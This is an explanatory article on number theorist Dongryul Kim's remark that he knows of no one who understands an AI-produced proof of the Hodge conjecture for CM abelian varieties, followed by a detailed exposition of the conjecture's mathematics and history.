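# Dongryul Kim on using an AI proof that perhaps nobody understands

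## What Kim said, and about which proof

Dongryul Kim is a number theorist in London. On 28 November 2026 the *Financial Times* quoted him on a geometry theorem that an AI model had proved. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had released the proof on 6 October with several hundred other results. The theorem is the rational Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, or the CM case for short. It concerns certain highly symmetric shapes defined by polynomial equations. Every topological feature of these shapes that has the right form to come from smaller shapes defined by such equations does come from them. The theorem simplifies part of Kim's research, but he did not know whether anyone understands the proof.

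Век quotes three sentences from Kim in *Математики не всегда понимают доказательства, которые находит ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report whose title means "Mathematicians do not always understand the proofs that AI finds". Kim thought it was good, as a matter of pure mathematics, that the problem now has a solution. He was less comfortable with how the solution came about, because he still did not know whether anybody understands the proof. He said this puts everyone in "a very strange position". Outside the quotation, the reporter writes that the theorem removed a number of technical difficulties from Kim's work, but does not say how large they were.

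Kim's second sentence is weaker than "Nobody understands this proof", which is a claim about every mathematician alive. A single specialist who had worked through the argument would refute that claim. Kim was describing only the limits of his own knowledge, so his sentence would stay true if such a specialist existed and he had not heard of them. It does imply that he does not understand the proof by his own standard, since otherwise he would know that somebody does. His not knowing of anyone else is also some evidence that few people understand it, because he has a use for the theorem and might well have heard of a reader who had mastered it. But the proof had been public for less than eight weeks, and someone may have been studying it without telling anyone.

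Kim spoke of the problem as solved, and in the words quoted he also did not say that the proof might be wrong. The caution that nobody has yet finally confirmed the proof's correctness comes from Век, and so does the broader complaint that specialists often cannot check proofs of this kind. Nothing in the quotation supports the idea that Kim doubted the theorem, though a reader who does not separate his words from the rest of the article will think he did.

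Kim did not explain why he used the word "strange", at least in the sentences quoted, but a natural reading is that the CM proof has no human author who understands it. A new theorem ordinarily comes with at least one person who understands it, the one who proved it, and a reader who gets stuck can write to that person. So for most of the history of mathematics, the question of whether anyone understands a given new proof hardly came up. In the CM case, Kim is glad of the result and can use it, but he knows of no one who could explain to him why it is true.

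### Who Kim is

The news report identifies Kim only as a researcher from London. The mathematician who fits the name, the city and the subject has a web page, written in April 2026, on which Kim introduces himself as a fifth-year doctoral student at Stanford, advised by Richard Taylor and Pol van Hoften, who will be at Imperial College London from September. He studied at Harvard before that. (He also warns visitors that he is neither the topologist Dongryul M. Kim nor the singer-songwriter Kim Dong-ryul.)

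His main interests are number theory and algebraic geometry, particularly the *p*-adic geometric objects used in the Langlands program. For a prime *p*, the *p*-adic numbers are a number system in which two numbers count as close when a high power of *p* divides their difference. The Langlands program is a large set of related conjectures that connect number theory to the theory of symmetry. Two of the papers Kim lists, both with Patrick Daniels, van Hoften and Mingjia Zhang, concern the cohomology of Shimura varieties. Shimura varieties are spaces that number theorists use to connect geometry with arithmetic, and many of them classify abelian varieties with extra structure.

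Judging by their titles, none of the papers on Kim's list is about the Hodge conjecture. He is best described as someone who works in a nearby area and uses the result. He is therefore a good source on whether the theorem is useful, but a less direct one on whether anyone understands the proof. The people most likely to have read it closely are specialists in Hodge theory and algebraic cycles, and he may or may not be in touch with them.

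### How old the problem is

The Hodge conjecture was 76 years old when OpenAI released its proof of the CM case, counting from Hodge's presentation of it in 1950, though popular accounts sometimes call it a century old. W. V. D. Hodge, a Scottish mathematician, did the underlying work between 1930 and 1940 and spoke about it at the 1950 International Congress of Mathematicians, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI杀疯了！五天内再破千禧年数学难题，霍奇猜想也要被攻破了？* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Cao writes in *André Weil and the Hodge Conjecture* that the congress awarded the first Fields Medals after the war, and that Hodge presented the original version of the conjecture there five days after a plenary lecture by Weil.

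The general conjecture is also much wider than the theorem Kim was talking about. It concerns all smooth projective varieties over the complex numbers, while the CM case covers one special family of them. The general conjecture is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution.

### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI announced the release in a short post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It attributed the results to an internal frontier model, which it had not released to the public, and put the papers on the code-sharing site GitHub. An independent group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had advised the company on how to publish. OpenAI also promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on understanding the major results that AI produces, so it evidently expected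 that understanding would have to come afterwards.

OpenAI sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups, one for each problem or cluster of related problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it produced results for roughly one in eleven. By Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's count in *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions of special cases for another 27%. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest were general proofs.

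Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, meaning one running copy of the model that works on the task by itself, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A month earlier, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took some 10,000 agents working together and cost millions of dollars in computing, according to a Scientific American passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI said the October results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000 per result.

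These averages probably do not describe the CM case. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveyed 38 of the 372 groups with the help of AI readings of the papers. Xie notes that OpenAI's repository lists the CM case as one of two results that came from outside its fixed computation procedure. The other seems to be the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a partial form of the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers, since Leech and colleagues found the same remark attached to it. They take the remark to mean that the model worked on that problem for far more than three hours. The same may well be true of the CM case, though a result from outside the procedure need not have taken much computing. Either way, there is no good reason to assume that the theorem Kim uses came from one prompt and an afternoon of computing.

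By 19 October experts had unpacked the proof of one of the two exceptional results, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) singled it out from other recent AI proofs for that reason. Almost six weeks later Kim still could not say whether experts had unpacked the proof of the other, the CM case. The difference is surely due in part to attention. Progress towards the Riemann hypothesis interests number theorists of every kind, while fewer people have the background for a proof about algebraic cycles on abelian varieties, and hundreds of other papers were competing for their time.

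Mathematicians foresaw this difficulty within days. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton expected that it would take months to check the proofs he cared about and then try to digest them. He found at a glance that the quality of the writing varied wildly. He also objected that OpenAI named no authors and did not send the papers to journals, which in his view made it impossible for the community to digest them. In the same collection, Nicholas Williams granted that mathematicians had learnt many new facts from the release, but held that the end goal must always be human understanding. Kim's remark in November has the same two parts, but he had one particular theorem in mind and a use for it.

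### What a proof is, and what Lean does

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from axioms or theorems already proved and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow logically from what came before. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even. Testing a billion pairs would give only evidence for this. A proof uses the fact that an even number is twice some whole number, so the two numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*, and their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is again twice a whole number. The arguments in research papers are far longer, and mathematicians leave out steps that a trained reader can supply and cite other people's theorems by name. To check such a paper, a reader has to rebuild the missing steps, which takes specialist knowledge and months of time. A reader who has done this has usually learnt a method from the argument. Xie makes this point about the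 October papers, saying that a proof certifies its theorem and also contains methods that others can use elsewhere.

Lean is a programming language in which one writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. Its small core program, the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. In the example above, a human reader accepts 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*) at sight, but Lean accepts it only when the code names the distributive law or calls a routine that finds it. Translating an ordinary proof into this form is called formalisation, and it makes the text much longer because everything the author left to the reader has to be written out. The kernel checks only whether the code proves the statement as written, so people still have to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. The kernel can accept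 a proof whose argument nobody has followed, so a Lean check could settle whether a proof is correct without answering Kim's question.

OpenAI supplied Lean versions for a little over two-fifths of the problems, and Scientific American, in the passage on Slashdot, described results checked this way as all but certain to be correct. The CM case had no Lean version when Xie recorded its status on 11 October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that some papers without a Lean version "could have issues". *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026), a November paper by other mathematicians on a closely related conjecture, nonetheless lists the CM case among theorems already proved, with no condition attached.

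## The problem: the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication

### Hodge classes and algebraic classes

A smooth projective variety is the set of complex solutions of a system of polynomial equations, including suitable points at infinity, with no corners or self-crossings. Its dimension *n* is the number of complex coordinates needed to describe it near any point. Each complex number has a real and an imaginary part, so a variety of dimension *n* has 2*n* real dimensions. For example, the solutions of *y*² = *x*³ − *x*, together with one point at infinity, form a curve, which is a variety of dimension one, shaped like the surface of a doughnut.

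Cohomology describes such a shape using linear algebra. For each whole number *k*, a variety *X* has a vector space *H*ᵏ, its cohomology in degree *k*, whose dimension is roughly the number of independent *k*-dimensional holes in *X*. The doughnut surface has two independent circles that cannot shrink to a point, one around the tube and one around the central hole, so its *H*¹ has dimension two. The elements of these spaces are called cohomology classes. Each subvariety, meaning a smaller variety inside *X*, has a class. If the subvariety has *p* fewer dimensions than *X*, its codimension is *p* and its class lies in degree 2*p*. A class is algebraic if it is a sum of classes of subvarieties with rational coefficients.

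Hodge's theory splits the cohomology further. With complex coefficients, one can represent every class by a differential form, an expression built from the differentials *dz*₁, …, *dz*ₙ of the coordinates and their complex conjugates *dz̄*₁, …, *dz̄*ₙ. A form has type (*p*,*q*) if each of its terms contains *p* plain and *q* conjugated differentials. Hodge proved that every class is a sum of classes of pure type in exactly one way. The class of a subvariety of codimension *p* always has type (*p*,*p*). This is because a subvariety of dimension *m* has only *m* complex coordinates, so a term with more than *m* plain or more than *m* conjugated differentials contributes nothing to an integral over it. The forms integrated over it have 2*m* differentials, so only terms with *m* of each kind can contribute, and by duality the class of the subvariety has type (*p*,*p*).

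A Hodge class is a rational cohomology class of type (*p*,*p*). Every algebraic class is a Hodge class, and the Hodge conjecture is the converse, that every Hodge class on a smooth projective variety is algebraic. In other words, the classes of subvarieties span the space of Hodge classes (van Geemen and Rapagnetta, *Hyperkähler sixfolds, abelian fourfolds of Weil type and a Hodge class*, 2026). Checking that a class is rational and has type (*p*,*p*) is linear algebra and doesn't require knowing any subvarieties. It is difficult to get from there to the polynomial equations that define them.

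The conjecture uses rational coefficients because the same claim with whole-number coefficients is false. Hodge originally asked about whole-number coefficients, and Atiyah and Hirzebruch found counterexamples in the early 1960s. Their counterexamples are torsion classes, which are not zero but become zero when multiplied by some positive whole number. A torsion class also becomes zero once complex coefficients are allowed, and zero has every type, so every torsion class is a Hodge class. They showed that on some varieties no combination of subvarieties has such a class. With rational coefficients one can divide by the multiple, so the torsion classes disappear. The rational conjecture is weaker, however, because for a Hodge class with whole-number coefficients it provides subvarieties only for some multiple of the class, and leaves open which multiple.

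Lefschetz proved the conjecture for classes of type (1,1) in the 1920s, showing that every such Hodge class comes from divisors, the subvarieties of codimension one. On a variety of dimension *n*, multiplying repeatedly by the class of a hyperplane section extends this result from degree 2 to degree 2*n* − 2. Degrees 0 and 2*n* are trivial, so the conjecture holds for every variety of dimension three or less. The first case beyond Lefschetz's theorem is classes of type (2,2) on fourfolds, which are varieties of dimension four.

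Divisors can also help in higher codimension. When two divisors cross, their intersection has codimension two, and its class is the product of theirs. If every Hodge class on a variety is a linear combination of products of divisor classes with rational coefficients, the conjecture holds for that variety.

### Abelian varieties and complex multiplication

An abelian variety of dimension *g* is a quotient of the space of *g* complex coordinates by a lattice. Debarre (2026) starts from this description in *Complex abelian varieties of Weil type*. The lattice consists of the whole-number combinations of 2*g* independent vectors, and two points count as the same in the quotient if their difference is in the lattice. Adding coordinates makes the quotient a group. For *g* = 1, every lattice gives an elliptic curve, but in higher dimensions only special lattices give a quotient that polynomial equations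 can describe.

The cohomology of an abelian variety of dimension *g* is easy to write down. Over the complex numbers, *H*¹ has the basis *dz*₁, …, *dz*_g, *dz̄*₁, …, *dz̄*_g, so its dimension is 2*g*, and products of these elements give the rest of the cohomology. On an abelian fourfold, the products of four of the eight basis elements form a basis of *H*⁴, which therefore has dimension 70. The products of two plain and two conjugated differentials have type (2,2) and span a subspace of dimension 36. Finding the rational classes in this subspace takes work.

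Most abelian varieties have very few Hodge classes. Debarre quotes a theorem of Mattuck that the only Hodge classes on a very general abelian variety are multiples of the powers of a single divisor class, so the conjecture holds trivially there. Extra symmetry creates extra Hodge classes, and abelian varieties with complex multiplication have as much commuting symmetry as their dimension allows.

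The simplest example is the elliptic curve *E* whose lattice is the square grid of points *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole numbers. Points on any elliptic curve can be multiplied by whole numbers. Points on *E* can also be multiplied by *i*, because a quarter turn takes the square grid to itself. If we also allow division by nonzero whole numbers, the multipliers form the field **Q**(*i*) of numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* rational.

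In dimension *g* the multipliers come from a CM field *L* of degree 2*g*. A number field of degree 2*g* has 2*g* embeddings, or ways of sitting inside the complex numbers. For example, **Q**(*i*) has two embeddings, one sending *i* to *i* and the other sending *i* to −*i*. A CM field has no embedding into the real numbers, so its embeddings form *g* conjugate pairs. It also contains a field of half its degree whose embeddings are all real. An abelian variety of dimension *g* has complex multiplication (CM) if a CM field of degree 2*g* acts on it. For a product of several abelian varieties, a product of such fields with total degree 2*g* may act instead.

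Milne (2022), in *Hodge classes on abelian varieties*, describes how the action affects cohomology. Over the complex numbers, *H*¹ splits into 2*g* lines, one for each embedding *s* of *L*, and each *a* in *L* acts on the line for *s* as multiplication by *s*(*a*). Each line has type (1,0) or (0,1), and conjugate embeddings have opposite types, so the set Φ of embeddings of type (1,0), called the CM type, contains exactly one member of each conjugate pair. The field and the CM type determine the abelian variety up to isogeny (a surjective map with finite kernel), and isogenies don't affect whether the Hodge conjecture holds. For the conjecture, a CM abelian variety is therefore described by a number field and a choice of half its embeddings, with no continuous parameters.

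### Pohlmann's counting rule

Pohlmann showed in *Algebraic cycles on abelian varieties of complex multiplication type* (1968) how to find all the Hodge classes from these data. For each set Δ of 2*p* embeddings, the product of their lines is a line in degree 2*p*, and these lines together make up the cohomology in that degree. The line for Δ has type (*p*,*p*) exactly when *p* members of Δ lie in Φ and the other *p* lie in the conjugate set Φ̄.

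The Galois group consists of the symmetries of the relevant algebraic numbers that keep every rational number fixed, such as the exchange of *i* and −*i*. These symmetries permute the embeddings, and hence the sets Δ, but leave every rational class unchanged. So if a rational class has a component along Δ, it also has one along every set to which the Galois group moves Δ, and each of these components must have type (*p*,*p*) too. Conversely, if all the images of Δ are evenly split, one can combine their lines into rational classes.

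This gives Pohlmann's rule. A set Δ of 2*p* embeddings contributes to the Hodge classes if and only if Δ and all its Galois images each have *p* members in Φ and *p* in Φ̄. The number of such sets is the dimension of the space of Hodge classes in degree 2*p*. Finding the Hodge classes of a CM abelian variety therefore takes a finite check, but the rule does not give any subvarieties.

### The example *E* × *E*

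An example is the surface *E* × *E*, where *E* is the elliptic curve of the square grid. One copy of **Q**(*i*) acts on each factor. This gives four embeddings, which we label by their lines *dz*₁, *dz̄*₁, *dz*₂ and *dz̄*₂. The CM type Φ consists of *dz*₁ and *dz*₂. The only symmetry in the Galois group besides the identity is complex conjugation, which exchanges *dz*₁ with *dz̄*₁ and *dz*₂ with *dz̄*₂. In degree two, the rule concerns the six sets of two embeddings.

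| Set of two embeddings | Members in Φ | Members in Φ after conjugation | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dz*₁, *dz*₂ | 2 | 0 | no |
| *dz̄*₁, *dz̄*₂ | 0 | 2 | no |
| *dz*₁, *dz̄*₁ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| *dz*₂, *dz̄*₂ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| *dz*₁, *dz̄*₂ | 1 | 1 | yes |
| *dz̄*₁, *dz*₂ | 1 | 1 | yes |

Four sets pass, so the Hodge classes form a space of dimension four. Lefschetz's theorem guarantees that curves on the surface account for all of them, and here one can name the curves. For a multiplier α, the points (*x*, α*x*) form a curve on *E* × *E*, the zero set of *z*₂ − α*z*₁. Up to a constant factor its class is

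(*dz*₂ − α *dz*₁)(*dz̄*₂ − ᾱ *dz̄*₁) = *dz*₂*dz̄*₂ − ᾱ *dz*₂*dz̄*₁ − α *dz*₁*dz̄*₂ + |α|² *dz*₁*dz̄*₁.

With α = 0 the curve is *E* × {0}, and its class is *dz*₂*dz̄*₂. The curve {0} × *E* has the class *dz*₁*dz̄*₁. With α = 1 the curve is the diagonal, and subtracting the two classes already found from its class leaves −(*dz*₂*dz̄*₁ + *dz*₁*dz̄*₂). With α = *i* the same subtraction leaves *i*(*dz*₂*dz̄*₁ − *dz*₁*dz̄*₂), which is not a multiple of the previous expression. The four classes are therefore independent, and they span the space of Hodge classes.

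The last curve exists only because *E* has complex multiplication. For an elliptic curve without it, the classes of type (1,1) on the product still form a complex space of dimension four, but the rational classes among them have dimension three. Complex multiplication adds one independent Hodge class and the curve that accounts for it. Tate proved that on a product of any number of elliptic curves, with or without complex multiplication, products of divisor classes span the Hodge classes in every degree.

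### What goes wrong in dimension four

In the early 1960s Mumford and Tate hoped to prove the conjecture for all abelian varieties by showing that divisors always suffice. Mumford then found a CM fourfold on which they do not, according to *The Tate and Standard Conjectures for Certain Abelian Varieties* (2021). One can check such an example by hand using Pohlmann's rule.

The polynomial *x*⁴ − 4*x*² − *x* + 1 has four real roots, *r*₁ to *r*₄. Let *L* be the degree-eight field generated by one root and *i*. Each of its eight embeddings sends the root to some *r*ⱼ and sends *i* to *i* or −*i*. We label the embedding *j*+ if it fixes *i* and *j*− if it sends *i* to −*i*, so complex conjugation exchanges *j*+ with *j*−. The Galois group is as large as possible, containing every permutation of the four roots, both with and without the exchange of *i* and −*i*. We take the CM type Φ = {1+, 2+,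 3−, 4−}.

In degree two, only the four conjugate pairs {*j*+, *j*−} pass the test. Any other set of two embeddings fails because some permutation of the roots moves it entirely into Φ. For instance, one permutation sends {1+, 4+} to {1+, 2+}, and another sends {2+, 1−} to {1+, 3−}. The divisor classes therefore form a space of dimension four, and each product of two divisor classes lies in the span of the lines that correspond to unions of two conjugate pairs.

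In degree four there are 70 sets of four embeddings, and eight of them pass. Six are unions of two conjugate pairs, so products of divisors account for them. The other two are {1+, 2+, 3+, 4+} and {1−, 2−, 3−, 4−}. The first has two members in Φ, namely 1+ and 2+. Permuting the roots leaves it unchanged, and exchanging *i* and −*i* turns it into the second, which also has two members in Φ. Both sets therefore pass, but neither contains a conjugate pair, so they contribute a two-dimensional space of Hodge classes that does not come from products of divisors. If these classes are algebraic, then the fourfold contains surfaces that do not come from intersecting divisors, and the counting does not show where to find them.

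### Weil classes

When Tate told Weil about Mumford's example in 1965, Weil saw that most of the complex multiplication in it was irrelevant. In the example above, the two leftover sets depend only on where the embeddings send *i*. All that matters is that the small field **Q**(*i*) acts, with *i* acting as *i* on half of the coordinate directions and as −*i* on the other half.

Let *K* be the imaginary quadratic field **Q**(√−*d*), where *d* is a positive whole number. An abelian variety *A* of dimension 2*n* is of Weil type if *K* acts on it and √−*d* acts as √−*d* on *n* of the coordinate directions and as −√−*d* on the other *n*. Over the complex numbers, *H*¹ then splits into two halves according to how *K* acts. Each half contains *n* plain and *n* conjugated directions, so the product of all the directions in one half has type (*n*,*n*). The two products span a two-dimensional space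 with a rational basis, and the elements of this space are the Weil classes.

Van Geemen and Rapagnetta briefly explain why divisors cannot produce these classes on a typical fourfold of Weil type, where the divisor classes are the multiples of a single class ω. An element *x* of *K* multiplies ω by *x*x̄, so it multiplies ω² by (*x*x̄)². But on the space of Weil classes, *x* acts with the factors *x*⁴ and x̄⁴. So ω² is not a Weil class, and the space of Hodge classes in the middle degree has dimension three instead of one. They also note that if one nonzero Weil class is algebraic, its images under *K* are algebraic and span the space of Weil classes, so it is enough to prove that one is algebraic.

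Fourfolds of Weil type come in families with four parameters, and a typical member has no complex multiplication beyond *K*. Weil thought that the classes on them might well be counterexamples to the conjecture. *Secant sheaves and Weil classes on abelian varieties* (Markman, 2025) reproduces a letter to Serre in which Tate reported Weil's reply. Weil said that since Tate and Mumford seemed to believe the conjecture, it was "up to you to exhibit algebraic cycles" for these classes, and that he would try to show there were none. Algebraic cycles are formal combinations of subvarieties. Weil published the construction in 1977 without having settled the question.

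### Deligne's theorem and André's reduction

Weil's provocation led to the next result, Deligne's theorem that every Hodge class on an abelian variety is absolute. As Cao tells the story, Benedict Gross was looking for a thesis topic when he heard Weil speak about how one might attack the conjecture. Gross adapted the idea to a different problem and explained the outcome to Deligne, who asked whether he had proved the Hodge conjecture. Gross had not, but a few weeks later Deligne sent him a three-page manuscript that grew into the theorem.

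A Hodge class is absolute if its image is a Hodge class no matter which symmetry of the complex numbers we apply to the coefficients in the variety's equations. Apart from complex conjugation, these symmetries are discontinuous, and the new variety can have a different shape, so there is no obvious reason why the image of a Hodge class should be a Hodge class. But subvarieties go to subvarieties, so the image of an algebraic class is algebraic and therefore a Hodge class. The Hodge conjecture would thus imply that every Hodge class is absolute, and Deligne's theorem establishes this for all abelian varieties. This rules out one way of finding a counterexample, but the theorem does not produce any subvarieties, and a class can be absolute without anyone knowing how to show that it is algebraic.

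Deligne's proof uses CM abelian varieties and a broader kind of Weil class, which allows a CM field of any degree *e* in place of the quadratic field *K*. Let *d* now be the dimension of *H*¹ over this field. The abelian variety is of Weil type if, at each of the *e* embeddings, exactly half of the *d* lines in *H*¹ have type (1,0). Multiplying together the *d* lines at each embedding then gives an *e*-dimensional space of Hodge classes in degree *d*. The variety is of split Weil type if it also carries a suitable Hermitian form, a kind of inner product with values in the field, that vanishes on a subspace of dimension *d*/2.

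André proved in 1992 that for every CM abelian variety *A* there are abelian varieties of split Weil type, and maps from *A* to them, such that each Hodge class on *A* is a sum of Weil classes pulled back along the maps. Pulling back an algebraic class gives an algebraic class, so the CM case follows if the Weil classes on abelian varieties of split Weil type are algebraic.

Milne's proof of this takes less than a page and uses Pohlmann's rule. It starts with a set Δ of 2*p* embeddings that satisfies the rule, and a CM field *M* that contains all the images of *L* and is closed under the Galois group. For each *s* in Δ, the CM type Φ of *A* gives a CM type on *M*: an embedding *t* of *M* belongs to it if *t* after *s* belongs to Φ. Each of these types gives an abelian variety with complex multiplication by *M*, and Milne takes the product of all 2*p* of them. *M* acts on all the factors at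 once. At an embedding *t*, the number of lines of type (1,0) is the number of members of Δ that *t* moves into Φ. By Pohlmann's rule, that number is *p*, half of 2*p*, for every *t*. The condition for Δ to give Hodge classes on *A* is therefore the same as the condition for the product to be of Weil type, and a further calculation shows that the product is split.

The reduction increases the dimension. In the example with the quartic polynomial, the smallest possible *M* has degree 48. Each of the four factors then has dimension 24, and the construction replaces a Hodge class on a fourfold by a Weil class on an abelian variety of dimension 96. The reduction is unnecessary here because the leftover classes are already Weil classes for **Q**(*i*). In general, though, André's reduction leads to large fields and high dimensions, so results about small fields and low dimensions are not enough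 for a proof.

Hazama's *On the General Hodge Conjecture for Abelian Varieties of CM-type* shows that if the Hodge conjecture holds up to codimension two for all CM abelian varieties, then it holds for them in every codimension. Lefschetz's theorem covers codimension one, so we only need to consider sets Δ with four members. Combined with André's reduction, this leaves the Weil classes in degree four, for CM fields of every degree *e*, on abelian varieties of dimension 2*e*.

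### Markman's theorems

For a long time, the only progress on Weil classes was for particular quadratic fields. For a given *K* and dimension, the abelian varieties of Weil type fall into infinitely many families, distinguished by an invariant called the discriminant. One value of the discriminant corresponds to split Weil type. Schoen proved that the Weil classes are algebraic for **Q**(√−3), on all fourfolds and on split sixfolds, and Koike did the same for **Q**(√−1). Markman (2023), in *The monodromy of generalized Kummer varieties and algebraic cycles*, was the first to treat all quadratic fields together, though only for split fourfolds.

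The decisive paper, *Cycles on abelian 2n-folds of Weil type from secant sheaves* (Markman, February 2025), proved that the Weil classes are algebraic on every split sixfold, for every imaginary quadratic field. The argument begins with a curve of genus three, whose surface has three holes. The curve sits inside an abelian threefold, its Jacobian. The product of the Jacobian with its dual, a companion abelian threefold, is a sixfold on which *K* acts with Weil type. Markman constructs a sheaf on the sixfold from several shifted copies of the curve. Sheaves generalise vector bundles and have characteristic classes, which are always algebraic. One of these classes is the sum of a nonzero Weil class and a combination of divisors, so the Weil classes are algebraic on this one sixfold.

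To get from there to the other sixfolds, Markman deforms the sheaf along with the variety, which is not always possible. A theorem of Buchweitz and Flenner allows it if the sheaf is semiregular, a technical condition, and its characteristic classes remain Hodge classes during the deformation. Markman had designed the sheaf so that they would. Making it semiregular took much more work and required a modified version of the sheaf. Once the Weil classes are algebraic on all nearby sixfolds, they are algebraic throughout the nine-parameter family. This includes the family's CM sixfolds, even though they cannot themselves be deformed without losing their complex multiplication.

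The case of fourfolds follows from that of sixfolds by an argument that goes back to Schoen. Discriminants multiply when one takes products, so for a fourfold of Weil type with any discriminant, one can choose an abelian surface of Weil type whose product with it is a split sixfold. The Weil classes on the sixfold are algebraic by Markman's theorem, and those on the surface by Lefschetz's. Multiplying these classes together and projecting to the fourfold gives every Weil class there. Moonen and Zarhin had shown in the 1990s that the Hodge classes on an abelian fourfold all come from divisors and Weil classes, except on products of two surfaces, which Ramón Marí dealt with separately. The Hodge conjecture therefore holds for all abelian fourfolds. In dimension five, a further classification by Moonen and Zarhin reduces the conjecture to fourfolds and divisors, and Li (2026), in *The Tate conjecture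 for abelian fivefolds over finite fields*, counts it as proved for all abelian varieties of dimension at most five.

Other mathematicians have since proved parts of this by different methods, and by the summer of 2026 there were several independent ways to find some of the cycles that Weil had doubted anyone would find. Floccari and Fu, in *The Hodge conjecture for Weil fourfolds with discriminant 1 via singular OG6-varieties* (2025), proved the conjecture for split fourfolds and all their powers. In July 2026, Van Geemen and Rapagnetta gave another proof for split fourfolds, with a fairly explicit description of the subvarieties. They map the fourfold into a six-dimensional space of a well-studied kind and pull back a characteristic class that every such space has.

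### Which cases stayed open

By the end of September 2026 the conjecture was thus a theorem for CM abelian varieties of dimension at most five. In higher dimensions it was a theorem for certain kinds, including Tate's products of elliptic curves. Tankeev and Ribet had proved it for simple abelian varieties of prime dimension and their powers by showing that divisors suffice. ("Simple" means that the variety has no smaller abelian variety inside it apart from a point.) That September, Li (2026), in *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture*, added all powers of CM fourfolds. This goes beyond the result for the fourfolds themselves, because a power can have Hodge classes that do not come from those of its factors. For a simple CM fourfold, Li shows that either divisors generate all the Hodge classes on all the powers, or the Weil classes of exactly one imaginary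 quadratic field inside *L* supply the rest, and these are algebraic by Markman's theorem.

No theorem covered all CM abelian varieties from dimension six upwards. After the reductions of André and Hazama, it would have been enough to prove that the Weil classes in degree four are algebraic on every abelian variety of split Weil type with an action of a CM field of degree four or more, where *H*¹ has dimension four over the field. Markman had proved the corresponding statement for fields of degree two, where the varieties have dimension four. For fields of degree four they have dimension eight, and the dimension grows without limit as the degree of the field increases.

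Mostaed (2026), in *McMullen's Curve, the Weil Locus, and the Hodge Conjecture for Abelian Sixfolds*, describes the question about Weil classes on sixfolds outside Markman's discriminant as completely open. The CM case does not require an answer for those families as a whole, because André's reduction uses only split Weil type.

Markman had already begun work on fields of higher degree. In September 2025, *Secant sheaves on abelian n-folds with real multiplication and Weil classes* (Markman 2025) extended the construction of the sheaf from quadratic fields to all CM fields. Its examples start from a curve of genus four whose Jacobian has extra symmetry by a real quadratic field, and they lead to abelian varieties of dimension eight, the smallest dimension that the open question concerns. The sheaf's characteristic class stays a Hodge class under every deformation of the right kind, but Markman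 wrote that semiregularity had not yet been addressed. In the survey of the same month, Markman expressed only the hope that a stronger semiregularity theorem, itself speculative, would give the Weil classes on some abelian varieties of dimension eight or more.

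## How the theorem enters Kim's field

Number theorists study equations modulo prime numbers, while the Hodge conjecture concerns shapes over the complex numbers. The CM case matters to number theorists because J. S. Milne proved, in a paper published in 1999, that the Hodge conjecture for all CM abelian varieties implies the Tate conjecture, its counterpart over finite fields, for all abelian varieties over those fields. Kim works on Shimura varieties, whose points modulo a prime often correspond to abelian varieties over finite fields.

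### The Tate conjecture over finite fields

From here on, *p* is a prime number and *r* is a codimension. A finite field has *q* elements, where *q* is a power of *p*. When *q* = *p*, it consists of the whole numbers modulo *p*. The elliptic curve *E* of the square grid has the equation *y*² = *x*³ − *x*, which also makes sense modulo 5. Trying all values of *x* and *y* modulo 5 gives seven solutions, so with the point at infinity the curve has eight points.

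A finite field has no complex conjugation, so classes have no Hodge type. The Frobenius map is used instead. It raises every coordinate to the *q*-th power and fixes exactly the points with coordinates in the field. For each prime ℓ other than *p*, Frobenius acts on a cohomology theory with ℓ-adic coefficients, where it multiplies the class of a subvariety of codimension *r* by *q*ʳ. A Tate class is any class in degree 2*r* on which Frobenius acts in this way, possibly after one enlarges the finite field. Every algebraic class is therefore a Tate class. The Tate conjecture is the converse, that algebraic classes span all the Tate classes with ℓ-adic coefficients.

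The surface *E* × *E* shows how this compares with the Hodge conjecture. Modulo 5, Frobenius acts on the two lines of *H*¹ of *E* as −1 + 2*i* and −1 − 2*i*. These numbers have product 5 and sum −2, which gives the correct point count, 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. In degree two, Frobenius multiplies four of the six products of lines by 5, and these are the four sets that passed Pohlmann's test. It multiplies the other two by −3 − 4*i* and −3 + 4*i*, and no positive power of either number is a power of 5. The Tate classes modulo 5 are therefore the reductions of the Hodge classes.

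Modulo 3 there are more such classes. Over the field with nine elements, Frobenius acts on all of *H*¹ as −3, so it multiplies all six products by 9, and all six count. The two additional classes have no counterpart on the complex surface, but they also come from curves. Modulo 3, the map that cubes both coordinates sends *E* to itself. Its graph is a new curve on *E* × *E*, and composing the map with multiplication by *i* gives a map whose graph is another.

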